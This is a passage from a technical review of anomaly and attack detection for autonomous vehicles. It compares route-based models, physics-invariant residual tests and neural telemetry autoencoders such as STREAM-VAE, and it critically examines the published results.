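Vehicles can instead share their control signals directly. In the design by Thekke Kanapram and colleagues, each vehicle has a copy of the other's model. The follower receives the leader's steering and power signals by radio and uses them to calculate the leader's anomaly score. The researchers simulated the radio link at 18 megabits per second. In open country, where 0.25% of messages were lost, the AUC fell from 90.4% to 86.7%. In a dense city with no line of sight between the vehicles, 3.1% were lost and the AUC fell to 70.6%.

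That is a large drop for losing about one message in 32. If the losses had only created false peaks in normal driving, one per lost message, the AUC could have dropped by about 3 points at most. Probably either some of the lost messages came from the 19 abnormal samples, or each loss disturbed several later predictions. Thekke Kanapram and colleagues suggest that distant vehicles send only their anomaly scores, while nearby vehicles share the full measurements. Sending only scores leaves less data to lose, but the receiving vehicle has to trust the sender's monitor.

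### Choosing signals for another vehicle

Steering with power is a reasonable first choice for a vehicle like iCab, but the published figures probably overstate how well it would work. In the U-turn test, Kanapram and colleagues used the same labelled drive to choose the best set of signals and to report its performance, so the chosen set may have scored highest partly by chance. If the scores of seven equally good sets each varied by 4 points at random, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. The usual remedy is to choose the signals on one group of abnormal drives and test them on another.

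The pedestrian tests provide a partial check because they used different manoeuvres. Steering with power did well again and detected all five events: the leader's stop, both of the follower's stops and both avoidance manoeuvres. With so few events, the true detection rate for similar manoeuvres could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

All five events were also correct driving. No test included a dragging brake, a worn steering motor or a faulty sensor, and the signals that reveal a sudden stop may not be the best ones for detecting a fault that develops over weeks. A dragging brake would mainly affect the relation between power and velocity, and that pair ranked second to last in the U-turn test.

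Velocity may also matter more on public roads than it did on campus. The iCabs drove slowly and within a narrow range of speeds, so velocity added little information. At 2 m/s, turning the wheels by 10 degrees gives the example vehicle a gentle sideways acceleration of 0.35 m/s². At 100 km/h, the same angle would require 68 m/s², about seven times gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide. A monitor that did not use velocity could not tell these cases apart.

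Information from outside the vehicle's controls can also help. The survey *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes RAIDS, an intrusion detector that checks messages inside the vehicle against the type of road and the driver's intention. It flags a command for sharp steering on a fast motorway, although the same command could be normal in a car park.

In 2022, Kanapram and colleagues extended the method in later iCab work, but they used the same two vehicles on the same 38 by 33 metre route and again tested emergency stops. After each drive that produced an alarm, they updated the model with the new data. On the last drive, pedestrians appeared at two places, and the updated model produced no high peaks.

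Because the model used only motor speed, what it learned about stopping applied anywhere on the route. This prevents repeated alarms for ordinary stops, but it would probably also make the model fail to flag a vehicle that stopped for no reason. A monitor that also recorded whether the vehicle had detected an obstacle could distinguish between the two.

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of signals on another vehicle. A useful repeat could use just one vehicle on several routes, with dozens of stops, swerves and deliberately introduced faults, and compare single signals as well as pairs. The researchers would need to fix the scaling and the alarm level before the test, and count detections per event as well as per sample.

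## Checking the vehicle against its physics

The iCab monitors were trained on one route, but a physics model can check a vehicle on any route by comparing how fast it turns with the rate its speed and steering command imply.

Akowuah and Kong, in *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), use the term "physical invariant" for a property that always holds because of the laws of physics. In their example, gravity pulls a vehicle down a hill when its brakes are off, so a satellite receiver that shows it standing still must be wrong. Akowuah and Kong also distinguish black-box models, which learn everything from data, from grey-box models, in which an engineer supplies the equations and estimates only the coefficients from data, a step called system identification. In these terms, iCab's models are black-box and the physics models in this section are mostly grey-box.

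### One steering command

*Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) gives figures for a full-size electric car. Its wheelbase is 3.0 metres, and its steering wheel turns 12.1 times as far as its front wheels. Suppose the software commands 121 degrees at the steering wheel while the car moves at 2 m/s. The front wheels should turn 10 degrees, and the bicycle formula predicts a yaw rate of

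$$\dot{\psi} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L} = \frac{2 \times 0.176}{3.0} = 0.118\ \text{rad/s} = 6.7^\circ/\text{s}$$

If the gyroscope measures 5.0 degrees per second, the residual is −1.7. The car is turning as if its front wheels were at only 7.5 degrees.

Whether that residual is large depends on the formula's usual error. In field tests at parking speeds, the formula explained 99.7% of the variance in the car's yaw rate, which leaves a typical error of about 5.5% of the yaw rate's standard deviation. If that standard deviation was 9 degrees per second, the typical error was about 0.5 degrees per second.

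The chi-square test turns this into a decision. It divides the squared residual by its variance or, for several signals, uses the matrix form:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{r^2}{\sigma^2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \chi^2 = r^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} r$$

Here $S$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals. If the errors follow a bell curve, the value for a single signal exceeds 3.84 in 5% of normal samples and 7.88 in 0.5%. For two signals, the limits are 5.99 and 10.60. The residual of −1.7 gives a value of about 12, so it would trigger an alarm at either level.

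The calculation assumes that the wheels have finished turning. If the steering has a time constant of 0.2 seconds, a healthy car reaches only 4.2 degrees per second in the first 0.2 seconds after the command. A formula without this lag would be wrong by 2.5 degrees per second, more than the fault in the example. Once the model includes the lag, it can also detect a slow steering motor. The table compares the prediction with a car whose worn motor has a time constant of 0.4 seconds:

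| Time after command | Predicted yaw rate | Measured yaw rate | Residual | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4.2°/s | 2.6°/s | −1.6°/s | 10.3 |
| 0.4 s | 5.8°/s | 4.2°/s | −1.6°/s | 10.0 |
| 0.6 s | 6.4°/s | 5.2°/s | −1.2°/s | 5.6 |
| 1.0 s | 6.7°/s | 6.2°/s | −0.5°/s | 1.1 |

At ten samples a second, only three samples exceed 7.88 before the worn motor catches up, so a monitor that requires five high scores in a row would never report the wear. A right turn gives the same numbers with the signs reversed, whether or not the training drives included one.

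### The Khepera tests

In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied the chi-square test to a Khepera, a small robot with two driven wheels. The robot crossed a room-sized test area at 5 centimetres a second, steering around three obstacles. The model predicted its position and heading from the commanded wheel speeds. Wheel encoders, a lidar and a motion-capture system in the room measured both.

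A residual alone does not show whether a wheel failed to follow its command or an instrument gave a wrong reading. The software therefore ran several estimators in parallel, each relying on a different instrument, and kept the one that best fitted the data. The method also estimated the fault's size. When Guo and colleagues altered the two wheel commands by 6,000 units each, the estimates averaged 5,975 and 5,892, although individual estimates varied by more than 1,000.

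The 20 experiments were 9 normal runs and 11 with faults or attacks, including a physically jammed wheel. On average, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.86% of normal moments and missed 0.97% of abnormal ones. The average detection delay was 0.35 seconds for sensor problems and 0.61 seconds for wheel problems. The paper's summary gives 0.40 seconds, the average of all 16 delays the paper lists. The jammed wheel took longest to detect, at 0.76 seconds. Most of the delay came from a waiting rule that kept bumps from triggering alarms. For wheel problems, three of the last six tests had to be positive before the monitor raised an alarm.

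These error rates are probably optimistic, because Guo and colleagues chose the alarm levels and waiting rules using the same 20 experiments. The robot also followed the same planned path each time, on an indoor floor and at a speed where its wheels would hardly slip.

### Control invariants, step by step

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, extended the idea to several types of vehicle. Their "control invariants" are equations that describe a vehicle and its controller together, so they predict how the vehicle responds to a target such as a requested steering rate. The method has five steps:

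1. **Choose the equations.** All ground rovers share one template and all four-rotor drones another. A simple standard controller stands in for the vehicle's own, whose code may be unavailable.
2. **Record missions.** Each vehicle carries out 20 varied missions. For one drone, the fit stopped improving after about five.
3. **Fit the coefficients.** Standard software finds the values that best match the recordings, which took about 13 seconds for each rover.
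4. **Predict during the drive.** The model calculates the expected response from the commands.
5. **Average and compare.** The software averages the squared difference between prediction and measurement over a time window, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a limit.

The fitted model has the form

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + D u_k$$

where $u$ is the target, $y$ the predicted response and $x$ the model's internal state. A Kalman filter would correct the state with every measurement. Here, the model runs without correction until the window ends and then restarts from the vehicle's measured state. The recorded missions also determine the length of the window and the limit. The window is the longest lag between the model's response and the vehicle's, and the limit comes from the largest error.

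Choi and colleagues tested the monitor on eleven combinations of vehicle and control software. Most were drones, and two were ground rovers, a real Erle-Rover and a simulated one. Monitoring added less than 2.3% to the computing load in every case, and less than 1% on the rovers. None of the eleven raised a false alarm in 20 new normal missions. The monitor detected every attack, on average within 0.2 seconds, though the researchers simulated the attacks in software. On the real rover, it detected an altered steering signal after 0.1 seconds and a false satellite position after 0.6 seconds.

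For a single vehicle, 20 missions without a false alarm are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the true rate could still be as high as one in seven missions at 95% confidence. The absence of false alarms across all eleven vehicles is more surprising. If each limit had equalled the largest error in the 20 recorded missions, and the new missions were of the same kind, each vehicle would have had a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance of none across all eleven would then have been about 1 in 2,000. Probably the limits included a margin or the new missions were easier.

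The fixed window is a weakness because normal errors early in the window can dilute a later fault. The Erle-Rover's window was 4.2 seconds, and its limit on the average squared error was 2.5. Suppose a fault produces a steady squared error of 5 and normal errors are negligible. If the fault begins with the window, the first sample triggers the alarm. If it begins 2 seconds into the window, the alarm comes 2 seconds late. A fault that begins at that point but lasts only one second goes undetected.

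### Nonlinear equations and a running sum

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) changed both the model and the scoring. Choi and colleagues used linear equations, which multiply each input by a fixed coefficient and add the results. A linear equation cannot multiply speed by steering, as the bicycle formula does. For example, a linear equation fitted at 2 m/s to predict yaw rate from steering angle alone would predict only half the true yaw rate at 4 m/s.

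Quinonez and colleagues used the nonlinear bicycle equations for a small autonomous car built on a radio-controlled chassis, and a similar set of physical equations for a drone. They fitted the coefficients by least squares and made predictions with an extended Kalman filter, the version for nonlinear equations. They replaced the window with a running sum called CUSUM:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - b)$$

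The allowance $b$ covers ordinary errors, and the alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 1 degree per second and a limit of 3, the steady residual of 1.7 in the steering example adds 0.7 to $S$ per sample and triggers the alarm on the fifth sample. If the residuals stay below 1, $S$ falls back to zero. $S$ is not reset at the end of a window, so the detection delay does not depend on when the fault begins.

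On the drone, this monitor detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%. The researchers' version of the earlier method, with a 3-second window, reached similar detection only with a false alarm rate of about 40%. The monitor also improved on the earlier method on the car, where it used about 2% of the processor's time. The detection test changed the model and the scoring together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. Quinonez and colleagues also showed that an attacker can sometimes stay below the alarm thresholds of such monitors.

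### Physics models with learned classifiers

A learned classifier can also decide whether a pattern is abnormal, in place of a limit on each residual. Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tried this on the QCar, a 2.7 kg model car. They used a bicycle model with tyre forces to choose which signals to record, including speed, steering angle, yaw rate and the distance to obstacles. They then blinded the car's depth camera with a laser on some drives and trained seven classifiers on 88,976 labelled samples.

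The best classifier was 83.8% accurate, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 22% of normal samples. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 3.98%, with no missed attacks, in a test with 3,893 normal samples. The split it describes would put about 9,000 normal samples in each test, so the 3.98% rate apparently comes from a different test. The two results are hard to reconcile.

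The physics model also has a problem, because the coefficients printed in the paper make a small yaw rate more than triple every second when the wheels are straight. In a real car driving normally, the yaw rate dies away. The cause is probably a sign error, which wouldn't necessarily have affected the classifiers, since they were trained on recorded signals.

The experiment did not test the car's response to commands. A QCar with a blinded camera still steers as commanded, so its yaw-rate residual should stay small while it drives towards an obstacle. The classifier could use the obstacle distance and had seen labelled examples of the attack, but it may not recognise a worn steering motor.

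The Arizona group continued this work in *GPS-IDS* (2024), which compared a bicycle model with 46,787 normal samples from another test vehicle, then used learned classifiers to detect false satellite positions. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) repeats the 2023 camera results and adds a test of software tampering, which the monitor detects by checking files against stored fingerprints, without using vehicle physics.

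### Recent work and full-size vehicles

The parking study is the clearest recent evidence that the simple steering formula works on a full-size car, though it tested how well the formula fits, not whether it detects faults. It also combined physics with learning more directly than the QCar work did. The formula supplies most of the yaw rate, and a neural network learns only the remainder. This reduced the error in predicted speed by about 27% compared with an otherwise identical network that predicted the whole yaw rate.

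Physical residuals are also still used in fast driving. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing system with two limits for each residual. Exceeding the lower limit puts the vehicle in a degraded mode. Exceeding the higher limit can trigger an emergency stop, but the satellite positioning and lidar residuals must both exceed theirs, since either sensor could fail alone.

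The near-perfect detection rates reported from 2017 to 2020 now look less typical. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on four-legged robots, gives standard residual detectors a detection rate of 35–75% with 5% false alarms in typical robotic environments. Detection may work better on cars, which are easier to model than legged robots because legged robots' feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground. But published detection rates for physics models still come mostly from drones, small robots and model cars, and those tests left out loads and road conditions that a full-size vehicle encounters.

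### Load, slope and grip

Load and slope mainly affect how fast the vehicle accelerates. The 600 kg example vehicle accelerates at 0.5 m/s² on flat ground when the controller commands 388 newtons at the wheels. With four passengers, it weighs 900 kg, and the same force accelerates it at only 0.28 m/s². An empty vehicle whose brake drags with a force of 130 newtons also accelerates at 0.28 m/s². On a 5% uphill slope, the same force barely accelerates even a healthy, empty vehicle.

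The yaw rate predicted from steering at low speed depends much less on such things, because the bicycle formula does not include mass or tyre forces. Worn tyres have a slight effect, because a smaller wheel turns faster at the same road speed. Losing 6 millimetres of tread from a wheel with a radius of 320 millimetres makes the calculated speed, and so the predicted yaw rate, about 2% too high.

At higher speeds, tyre forces matter. For small steering angles in radians, the dynamic bicycle equations give a steady yaw rate of

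$$\dot{\psi} = \frac{v\,\delta}{L + \dfrac{m v^2}{L}\left(\dfrac{l_r}{C_f} - \dfrac{l_f}{C_r}\right)}$$

where $m$ is the mass, $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and $C_f$ and $C_r$ are the sideways stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres. Consider an 1,800 kg car with a 3-metre wheelbase, its weight evenly divided and a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per radian at each axle. If soft front tyres lose 20% of their stiffness, the yaw rate falls by 0.3% at 2 m/s, 13% at 50 km/h and 37% at 100 km/h. The same monitor could therefore miss soft tyres in a car park and detect them easily on a motorway.

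A wet road lowers the speed at which the simple formula stops being reliable. For a car with a 3-metre wheelbase and its wheels turned 10 degrees, rain that reduces the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers that speed from 29 to 23 km/h. Above that speed, the wet road alone may cause a residual, but a car that turns less than commanded still has a problem.

The vehicle's own parts change as well. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) reproduces such changes on a DonkeyCar, a small model car, by disturbing its steering and throttle commands. The paper lists worn actuators, temperature, falling battery voltage and uneven friction as real causes of similar changes. The camera images still look normal, so the fault appears only in how the car moves.

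### Models that adapt

As with route models, the simplest remedy is to measure the changing condition, for example with a tilt sensor for the slope and suspension sensors for the load. Quinonez and colleagues found in simulation that wind gusts caused false alarms on their drone, and that adding wind measurements to the model helped prevent them. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each expected payload, which suits a delivery robot with three standard loads better than a bus whose load changes at every stop.

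*SPLIT* (2026) keeps a fixed physics model and adds a second model that learns the difference between the physics model's predictions and the vehicle's behaviour, updating as new data arrive. The physics model uses a constant vehicle mass, on the grounds that mass varies negligibly. That is reasonable for a test car with the same equipment on every run, but four passengers add 50% to the mass of the example vehicle. The second model would have to learn the passengers' effect as an error, and it could learn the effect of a dragging brake in the same way.

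Updating a model's estimates of physical quantities such as mass and brake drag makes it easier to distinguish a heavier load from a dragging brake. Under acceleration, four passengers and a 130-newton brake drag look identical. At a constant speed on flat ground, the passengers add only 44 newtons of resistance, while the brake still adds 130. Estimating mass and drag from both kinds of driving can therefore show which has changed. An engineer can then allow the estimated mass to vary between the empty and full weights of the vehicle, and set the monitor to raise an alarm if the mass leaves that range or the drag keeps growing.

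## Neural networks trained on vehicle telemetry

A neural network can learn the normal patterns in a vehicle's signals without a fixed route or an engineer's equations. Carmakers already record the necessary data, called telemetry, during test drives. Researchers at Mercedes-Benz and elsewhere have published several networks that detect anomalies this way, but the results vary so much between datasets that it is hard to say how well the approach works.

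### Forecasting the signals or rebuilding them

Most of these monitors use one of two designs. In the first, a forecasting network takes a stretch of recent data, such as the last ten seconds of steering, current and speed, and predicts the next values. The anomaly score is the residual, the difference between the predicted and measured values, as in the iCab monitors. The network uses one large set of learned weights instead of a separate equation for each word, so it can fit curves that the route model approximates with straight segments.

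An autoencoder works on a whole stretch of data, called a window. Its encoder turns the window into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the window from that code. Training adjusts both until they rebuild normal drives accurately. The code can carry only limited information, so the network must rely on regularities, such as the wheels turning faster when the car moves faster. If a wheel locks at speed, the decoder still tends to produce readings for a turning wheel, so the rebuilt window differs from the recorded one.

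Both designs treat a large error as a sign of abnormality. This works only if the network predicts or rebuilds abnormal data badly. Training does not guarantee that, because the training data contain only normal drives. A flexible network may learn to copy almost any smooth curve, including the curve that a fault produces.

### STREAM-VAE's signals and two paths

Özer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, published the autoencoder STREAM-VAE in November 2025. Its input is a window of 100 time steps with eight signals: brake torque, battery current, vehicle speed, the speeds of the two left wheels, two readings of the accelerator pedal, and the steering wheel's turning speed.

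These signals describe acceleration and braking well, and battery current serves as a proxy for motor power because battery voltage changes slowly. The signals describe steering less well. A steering sensor that has slipped by two degrees reports the same turning speed as a healthy one. The set also lacks yaw rate and sideways acceleration, and both wheel sensors are on the same side of the car, so the network can hardly check whether the car turned as commanded.

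STREAM-VAE is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its code holds 64 numbers per time step, more than the eight signals it describes, so the limit on information has to come from the training. The software adds random noise to the code and penalises codes that stray far from a standard bell curve. For each signal and time step, the decoder then produces an expected value $\hat{x}$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the score for a reading $x$ is

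$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(x-\hat{x})^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the battery current is 3 amperes from its expected value and $\sigma$ is 1 ampere, the score is 4.5 higher than for a perfect match. If $\sigma$ is 3 amperes, the score is only 0.5 higher. Large predicted variances therefore make the network's errors harder to detect from the score.

Normal driving contains brief spikes, such as a jab at the pedal, and slow drifts, such as a current that changes with load or temperature. A single code tends to describe the drifts better because they fill the whole window. One reading that is off by 10 standard deviations adds about as much to the window's average squared error as an error of 0.35 standard deviations in all 800 readings. Fitting the drifts better can therefore reduce the error more, so the network smooths the spikes away, and an ordinary pedal jab looks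 like an anomaly. Alternatively, the network raises the variance to allow for such errors, which makes real faults stand out less.

STREAM-VAE separates the two with a running average, which starts from the rule

$$b_k = 0.9\,b_{k-1} + 0.1\,x_k$$

If the current jumps from 20 to 120 amperes for one step, the average rises only to 30, and the other 90 amperes go to a path for fast changes. If the current rises by 10 amperes over a whole window, the average stays within about 1 ampere of it, and nearly all of the current goes to a path for slow changes. The network itself splits its internal features this way, not the raw signals, and learns how much weight to give the past. Each path has its own attention layer, which calculates how much each time step should draw on the others, and a gate mixes the two outputs.

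The decoder has several "experts", each of which outputs an expected value for every signal. The network averages these values with weights that depend on what the car is doing. One expert might come to suit city traffic and another the motorway. When the car moves between the two settings, the weights shift and the variance can stay small. A separate term adds brief jumps to the expected value and suppresses small jumps.

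### The test and its results

The recordings came from a fleet of test vehicles in several places over several days. At ten samples a second, the 40,000 records would cover 67 minutes of driving. Software altered short stretches of the data, 8.94% in all, to imitate six kinds of fault:

- a spike, in which a reading jumps briefly
- a drift, in which it moves slowly away from its true value
- a level shift, in which it jumps and stays there
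- a variance jump, in which it becomes noisier
- a flatline, in which it stops changing
- a correlation break, in which signals that normally move together no longer do.

Özer and colleagues compared STREAM-VAE with ten other detectors, tried 20 settings for each, and trained the chosen version five times with different random seeds. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five runs. AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would get an AUC-PR of about 0.089, the share of abnormal records.

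| Detector | Design | AUC-PR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM-VAE | Autoencoder | 0.532 ± 0.030 | 0.755 ± 0.027 |
| GDN | Forecaster that learns which signals are related | 0.498 ± 0.011 | 0.744 ± 0.003 |
| TFT-Residual | Forecaster | 0.479 ± 0.019 | 0.750 ± 0.014 |
| MA-VAE | Autoencoder | 0.451 ± 0.027 | 0.743 ± 0.015 |
| SIS-VAE | Autoencoder | 0.380 ± 0.030 | 0.753 ± 0.017 |
| OmniAnomaly | Autoencoder | 0.346 ± 0.008 | 0.686 ± 0.010 |
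| VS-VAE | Autoencoder | 0.258 ± 0.024 | 0.704 ± 0.012 |
| W-VAE | Autoencoder | 0.197 ± 0.008 | 0.633 ± 0.012 |
| Isolation Forest | Random splits of the data | 0.133 ± 0.003 | 0.610 ± 0.002 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Attention patterns | 0.132 ± 0.014 | 0.602 ± 0.024 |
| VASP | Autoencoder | 0.120 ± 0.001 | 0.599 ± 0.004 |

STREAM-VAE has the highest average on both measures, but its lead is small. In AUC-PR it is 0.034 ahead of GDN, about one standard deviation of its own runs, and AUC does not separate the top five detectors. Its lead over TFT-Residual in point-adjusted F1 (0.794 against 0.781) is also within the spread. The two forecasters did better than most of the autoencoders, so the results do not favour either design. The spread covers only the randomness of training, and other drives or injected faults could change the order.

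In the same paper, Özer and colleagues also removed parts of the network one at a time to find out which ones matter. The complete STREAM-VAE scored an AUC-PR of only 0.309 there, compared with 0.532 in the main test. They give no reason for the drop, which is more than six times STREAM-VAE's lead over GDN. Keeping only the fast path lowered the AUC-PR to 0.254, while keeping only the slow path lowered it to 0.297, a difference within the spread. The slow path therefore clearly helped, but the evidence for adding the fast one is weak.

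They also switched off parts of the trained decoder and measured how much worse it rebuilt each kind of fault. The fast path contributed most to rebuilding spikes, as intended. But rebuilding a fault more accurately reduces its error, which by itself makes the fault harder to detect. The parts contributed little on normal windows, where better rebuilding would help detection.

The reported recall of 11% at a false positive rate of 1% was probably measured by flagging the highest-scoring 1% of all records, rather than by allowing 1% of normal records to be flagged. Flagging 400 of the 40,000 records would find at most 11.2% of the abnormal ones, and STREAM-VAE, TFT-Residual and GDN all come within 0.3 percentage points of that limit, with almost no spread between runs. A recall of only 11% at an actual false positive rate of 1% would also be hard to reconcile with an AUC-PR of 0.532. If the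 recall was measured on the top 1% of records, about 98% of the records STREAM-VAE flagged were abnormal, which is a much better result than the 11% suggests.

The labeling may have lowered some of the other scores, because each window takes the label of its last record. For up to 99 records after a fault ends, the window still contains part of the fault but is labeled normal, so a high anomaly score there counts as a false alarm.

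### What injected faults can prove

Researchers inject faults because real ones are scarce. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a study of factory tests at Ford, included four confirmed faults among 3,174 transmissions. Even if a detector found all four, the result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with missing half of all such faults. Injection gives researchers hundreds of faults with exact start times, and they can vary the size of the faults to find the smallest one that a monitor detects.

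When researchers create an anomaly by editing one recorded signal, the other signals do not change in response. If they add 20 amperes to the recorded battery current for five seconds, the recorded speed stays the same, whereas in a real car the extra current would affect other parts of the car. A network can detect this mismatch and still miss a real fault whose effects are consistent with one another. Özer and colleagues reduced the problem by altering related signals together and keeping them within valid ranges. *AI-Driven Vehicle Condition Monitoring with Cell-Aware Edge Service Migration* (2025) used a cruder version, altering a randomly chosen half of the signals from a SEAT car.

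The STREAM-VAE test is also somewhat circular, because spikes and drifts are the two patterns the network was built to separate. Good results show that it detects these patterns, but not how often real faults produce them.

Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024), in *PATH*, simulated an electric car on 33 standard speed profiles, with random battery temperature and charge, and collected 3,273 normal drives. For another 284 drives, they created anomalies by altering the car or its surroundings before the simulation started, for example by switching off regenerative braking or cutting the requested motor torque by 10%. Because they did not edit the data afterwards, the effects spread through the signals as they would in reality. With less torque, the simulated driver presses the pedal further to hold the target speed. The choice of anomalies is debatable, since one of them is a headwind of 5 m/s,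 which real cars meet in ordinary weather.

These faults were much harder to detect. Correia and colleagues trained seven autoencoders on a mixture of normal and abnormal drives, as a company would have to do if nobody had checked its recordings. They also tested one method that needs no training. When the alarm level was set without labels, no detector had an F1 above 0.06, including VS-VAE, OmniAnomaly, VASP and SIS-VAE, which also appear in the STREAM-VAE comparison. The abnormal drives had raised the scores used to set the alarm level, so the detectors missed nearly all the faults.

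The best detector, TeVAE, scored 0.58 when the researchers used labels to choose the alarm threshold. When trained only on normal drives, it scored 0.63 with a threshold chosen without labels and 0.80 with the best threshold. Even then, its average detection delay was almost seven minutes, counting each missed fault as a delay of the fault's full length. Clean training data mattered more for these networks than the choice of design.

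### Private recordings and public data

Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler (2026), in *Surprised by Attention*, describe a fault that autoencoders are prone to miss, in which the steering command and the sideways acceleration each look normal but no longer match. A flexible network can reconstruct each signal from its own values in the window, so the reconstruction error stays small. Their network, AxonAD, therefore also monitors its own attention layer. At every time step, this layer produces a list of numbers, called a query, that determines which other steps it draws on. A second network predicts the query from past data alone. AxonAD scales the reconstruction error and the difference between the predicted and actual queries to comparable ranges and adds them.

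AxonAD was tested on a private recording of 19 signals with 80,000 time steps. The second half contained 30 labelled anomalies of the same six kinds as in the STREAM-VAE data, which suggests that these too were injected. AxonAD had an AUC-PR of 0.285 ± 0.014 over four runs, compared with 0.128 ± 0.030 for the next best detector.

*ECoLAD* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026), which appears to use the same recording, gives a very different impression of neural networks. It compared ten detectors, and the best was a simple histogram method that checks how rare each signal's value is, with an AUC-PR of 0.064. Three widely used networks, USAD, TranAD and OmniAnomaly, each scored 0.041. The paper describes 0.041 as nearly twice the level of chance, which it puts at 0.022. However, 0.022 appears to be the share of anomalies in the whole recording, including the clean half used for training. In the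 half used for testing, the share, and therefore the chance level, should be about 0.044, so the three networks did no better than guessing. Their AUCs in the AxonAD study, 0.46 to 0.47, were also no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

OmniAnomaly had scored almost four times chance level on the eight-signal data. The signals, faults or settings could explain the difference, but outsiders cannot determine which because Mercedes-Benz has published neither recording. The AxonAD comparison does not include STREAM-VAE among its baselines, so it is also unclear which of the team's networks is better. *Systematic Review* had already called for shared test data with known anomalies and found that few researchers published their models.

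PATH is a large public dataset. *DQS* (2025), a study of how to use a small number of expert labels, found no other public collection of separate test drives as large and diverse. PATH includes motor speed, motor torque and battery power, but not steering. An extension to the public nuScenes driving dataset includes steering, speed and motor torque, from which motor power can be estimated, but no labelled vehicle faults. None of the public datasets in these studies combines steering, power and speed with real, labelled faults.

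### Other work on control and powertrain signals

The highest scores on data that includes steering, battery, motor and speed signals come from a test bench. In *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation*, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) connected real control units to a simulated car and injected faults while it was running, so the control units could react to them. They trained an autoencoder on fault-free runs, adding noise to stop it from memorising them. On the electric car, the autoencoder had a precision of 99.7%, a recall of 95.7% and an F1 of 0.976.

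However, each faulty run repeated the driving profile of a healthy one. If the training data included those healthy runs, the network had already learned the normal signals for that drive, much as a route model does. Abboush and colleagues have not yet tested the network on road recordings.

Esashi, Lertpongrujikorn and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation CAN LM*, instead trained one general network on 44 signals from about 10,000 cars. They divided each signal's range into bins so that each reading became a token, like a word in a text, and trained the network to fill in hidden tokens. They then retrained it on labelled examples to recognise collisions. With ten normal sequences for every collision, its F1 score was 76%, compared with 81% for a simple statistical model that used signals chosen by insurance experts. With a hundred normal sequences for every collision, the scores were 54% and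 65%. The network also reads values only once per second, too infrequently to detect a steering motor that responds 0.2 seconds late.

Some similar-sounding work uses different data. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran et al., 2026) and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) use the tracks of surrounding road users. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt et al., 2025) combines the car's speed with weather, lanes and nearby vehicles. The autoencoder in *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) checks the order of message labels on the CAN bus, but not the values in the messages.

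### Networks and the clustered route model

The clustered route model needs much less data than a neural network. The iCab's four laps contain only 32 separate windows of 100 steps, which a network could memorise, whereas AxonAD had 40,000 time steps for training and validation. However, a network can combine recordings from many roads in one model, while adding roads to a route model would make its transition table even emptier.

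The route model is also easier to interpret than STREAM-VAE, because an engineer can trace an alarm to a particular word or transition. With STREAM-VAE, an engineer can split the anomaly score by signal and find, for example, that battery current contributed most. This breakdown is useful but can mislead, because the model encodes all the signals together, so a fault in one can distort the reconstruction of another.

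Computing time gives little reason to choose one network over another. STREAM-VAE took 262 seconds to train on a laptop and needs 2.45 milliseconds to score a window. Each iCab model took 14 seconds to train and needs 25 milliseconds to score a window, but its code was probably less efficient. In the ECoLAD test, which used reduced-size models, even the slowest of ten detectors scored 1,751 windows a second on a single processor thread. A car's control unit is slower than a laptop, but even at a tenth of the speed, that detector would keep up with 100 readings a second.

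Changes of driving mode cause problems for both the neural networks and the route model. Özer and colleagues say that forecasting networks overreact to gear changes and sudden loads, much as the route model can produce a false peak when it switches words. STREAM-VAE's experts are meant to prevent this, and removing them lowered its AUC-PR from 0.309 to 0.275, a modest effect given the spread of about 0.03. If a mode never occurred in training, the route model can detect that a sample is far from every known cluster, but a network may reconstruct the sample well or badly, and its designers can find out which only by testing.

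The route model is therefore more practical for a shuttle on one campus route. A carmaker with thousands of hours of recordings has more reason to try a neural network, but should also test a histogram method, because one outperformed several networks on a real car's signals.

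## From alarm to diagnosis and response

An alarm shows that the vehicle's signals differed from a prediction, but it does not identify the cause. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of drone anomalies, distinguishes between detecting that something is wrong, isolating the malfunctioning part, and identifying the size of the fault. Most of the monitors described so far do only the first. The vehicle has to respond within seconds, usually before anyone has isolated the fault.

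### Comparing the route alarm with the physics alarm

A vehicle that runs a route model and a physics model together gets a first clue from which of them raises an alarm:

| | Physics model quiet | Physics model alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Route model quiet** | Normal driving, or a problem that neither model can detect | A fault, an attack or a changed load on a familiar route |
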